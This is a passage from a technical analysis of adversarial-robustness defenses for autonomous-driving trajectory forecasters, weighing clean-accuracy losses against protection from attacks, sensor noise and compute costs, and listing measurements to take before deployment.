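| LaneGCN features, Argoverse 2, 1 m | SSAT | 0.79 → 1.20 | 4.52 → 2.67 | 18% |
| LaneGCN features, Argoverse 2, 1 m | Mixup-SSAT | 0.79 → 1.07 | 4.52 → 3.33 | 19% |
| LaneGCN features, Apolloscape, 1 m | SSAT | 1.78 → 1.87 | 3.93 → 2.90 | 8% |
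| LaneGCN features, Apolloscape, 1 m | Mixup-SSAT | 1.78 → 1.86 | 3.93 → 3.17 | 10% |
| Trajectron++, rounD, 0.25 m | Smoothing and training with control noise | 0.116 → 0.376 | 4.989 → 0.487 | 5% |

These shares are useful mainly for comparing defenses within one setting, because the forecasters, attacks and scores differ between settings. On Argoverse 1, Mixup-SSAT has a lower average error than both SSAT and the undefended forecaster if attackers alter between 13% and 33% of histories. On the other two datasets, it never has the lowest average error of the three.

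The break-even share also depends on the attack. For RobustTraj, it rises to 9% under Zhang and colleagues' milder search attack with a 0.5 m limit. Standard adversarial training never breaks even under that attack, because it raises the error on attacked inputs as well. If the original test missed the most damaging changes and RobustTraj's true attacked ADE were 4 m instead of 2.73 m, its break-even share would be 4%.

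The break-even share also depends on the undefended baseline. RobustTraj trains on extra generated drives. Compared with a baseline trained on equal data, its clean error would be an estimated 0.2 m higher, as discussed earlier, and it would break even at about 8%. In another comparison on Argoverse 1, Jiao and colleagues report a clean ADE of 1.32 m for LaneGCN instead of 1.43 m. With the lower figure as the baseline, the break-even shares for SSAT and Mixup-SSAT rise to 21% and 18%.

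### If attacks are much rarer than 2%

None of these defense studies estimates how often drivers attack forecasters, but a rate anywhere near 2% seems very unlikely. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* notes that most driving systems are black boxes to outsiders, which makes the white-box attacks in the table harder to carry out.

If 100 of a million histories are attacks, as in the earlier detector example, RobustTraj would add a total of about 50,000 m of error to the normal forecasts and remove 236 m from the attacked ones. The defense would be worthwhile only if a meter of error under attack mattered about 210 times as much as a meter in normal traffic.

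Accepting an extra 5 cm of average error in exchange for robustness might be worthwhile, because 5 cm seldom changes what a planner does, whereas an error of several meters can cause hard braking or a crash. But the same average increase could come from an extra 5 cm in every scene or an extra 5 m in one scene out of a hundred. In the second case, the defense would cause 10,000 large errors in a million histories, far more than attacks on 100 of those histories could.

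Cao and colleagues report two scores that help distinguish these cases. For AgentFormer with a 1 m limit, RobustTraj lowered the miss rate under attack by 37 percentage points but raised it on normal histories from 29 to 31%. Among the million histories, this means 37 fewer misses under attack and roughly 20,000 more in normal traffic. RobustTraj seems to do better on the second score, the share of predictions that leave the road, which fell from 30 to 7% under attack and stayed at 4% on normal histories, though rounding to whole percentages could hide thousands of extra cases.

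Counting misses treats every miss as equally dangerous. A miss in normal traffic may involve a car that is far away or behind the self-driving car, while an attacker can time a wrong forecast to do the most damage. This is the best argument for accepting a small loss of clean accuracy when attacks are rare, but it requires evidence about crashes and braking. Hagenus and colleagues likewise note that a large ADE doesn't necessarily lead to a collision. The planner test by Cao and colleagues didn't measure whether RobustTraj causes new collisions in normal traffic.

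Sensor noise could justify a defense even without attacks, because it affects almost every position history. Bahari and colleagues cite research in which forecasters did much worse in a full driving system than on clean benchmarks because of detection and tracking errors. In a nuScenes scene, they replaced the recorded positions with the output of a real detector and tracker. EqMotion's forecast moved far from its original path, while the smoothed version's forecast stayed within its bounds. This is only one scene, but it shows why a forecaster's error on the road will differ from its error on clean data.

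If tracker noise raised undefended AgentFormer's ADE by just 5 cm more than it raised RobustTraj's, the defense would make up for its lost accuracy even without attacks. The published tests of RobustTraj and SSAT don't include tracker noise. Robustness to worst-case changes probably helps with noise too, but random errors do much less damage than adversarial ones, so the possible benefit is smaller.

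### Training cost and run-time cost

Adversarial training makes development slower but hardly affects the finished forecaster's speed. RobustTraj takes about four times as much computation per update as normal training, and Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer for 50 passes through the data. Because this took so much computation, they used a smaller AgentFormer for their ablations. SSAT also attacks each example during training, and its autoencoder stays in the finished forecaster.

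Smoothing doesn't require retraining, but the car has to run the forecaster many times for each prediction. By a rough calculation, training RobustTraj on 250,000 examples for 50 passes means running the network about 37.5 million extra times. Each of these training runs takes about as much computation as three ordinary runs, so the total equals roughly 112 million forecasts. A car that uses smoothing and makes separate forecasts for ten vehicles twice a second, with 20 noisy copies each, does 380 extra runs a second. It would match RobustTraj's extra training computation after about 82 hours of driving, or 16 hours with 100 copies.

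For a car on the road, delay matters more than total computation. Running the copies in parallel reduces the delay, as Bahari and colleagues showed on a desktop graphics card, but a car's computer also has to run perception and planning. The main tests in *TrajRS* used 10,000 noisy copies per scene and covered only 500 samples because of the time this took. The method builds the smoothed forecast itself from these copies, so a car using it would also have to process 10,000 copies per scene or use fewer.

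### What to measure before deployment

A developer can't choose a defense from the published averages, because the costs depend on the forecaster, the sensors and the planner. Before deployment, the developer should require at least these measurements:

- **Clean error against a fair baseline.** The undefended forecaster needs the same architecture and the same extra data. Both versions also need several training runs, and preferably several divisions of the data, since Schumann and colleagues found in *STEP* that scores vary with the train-test split. A 5 cm difference from a single run may be chance.
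- **Error at the start of real maneuvers.** The developer should score braking, turning and lane changes separately and record how long each forecast takes to show the maneuver. At 15 m/s, a delay of half a second is 7.5 m of driving.
- **Large errors in normal traffic.** This means the share of forecasts that are wrong by several meters, for the most probable path as well as the best of K, with a scene-by-scene comparison of the two versions.
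- **Error on the car's own tracks.** The test should use output from the perception system that will supply the forecaster, including missing positions.
- **Error under adaptive attacks.** The attacks should target the complete system at several limits, and the developer should recompute the break-even share for each.
- **Collisions and unnecessary braking.** The planner has to drive with both forecasters, in normal traffic and under attack, while other road users react to it.
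- **The longest delay on the car's computer.** An average is not enough, since a crowded junction may need the most forecasts just when the planner has the least time.

The planner test needs by far the most data. If a defense causes no new collisions in $n$ independent scenes, the true rate of new collisions could be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 scenes therefore takes about 30,000 scenes of normal traffic with no new collisions.
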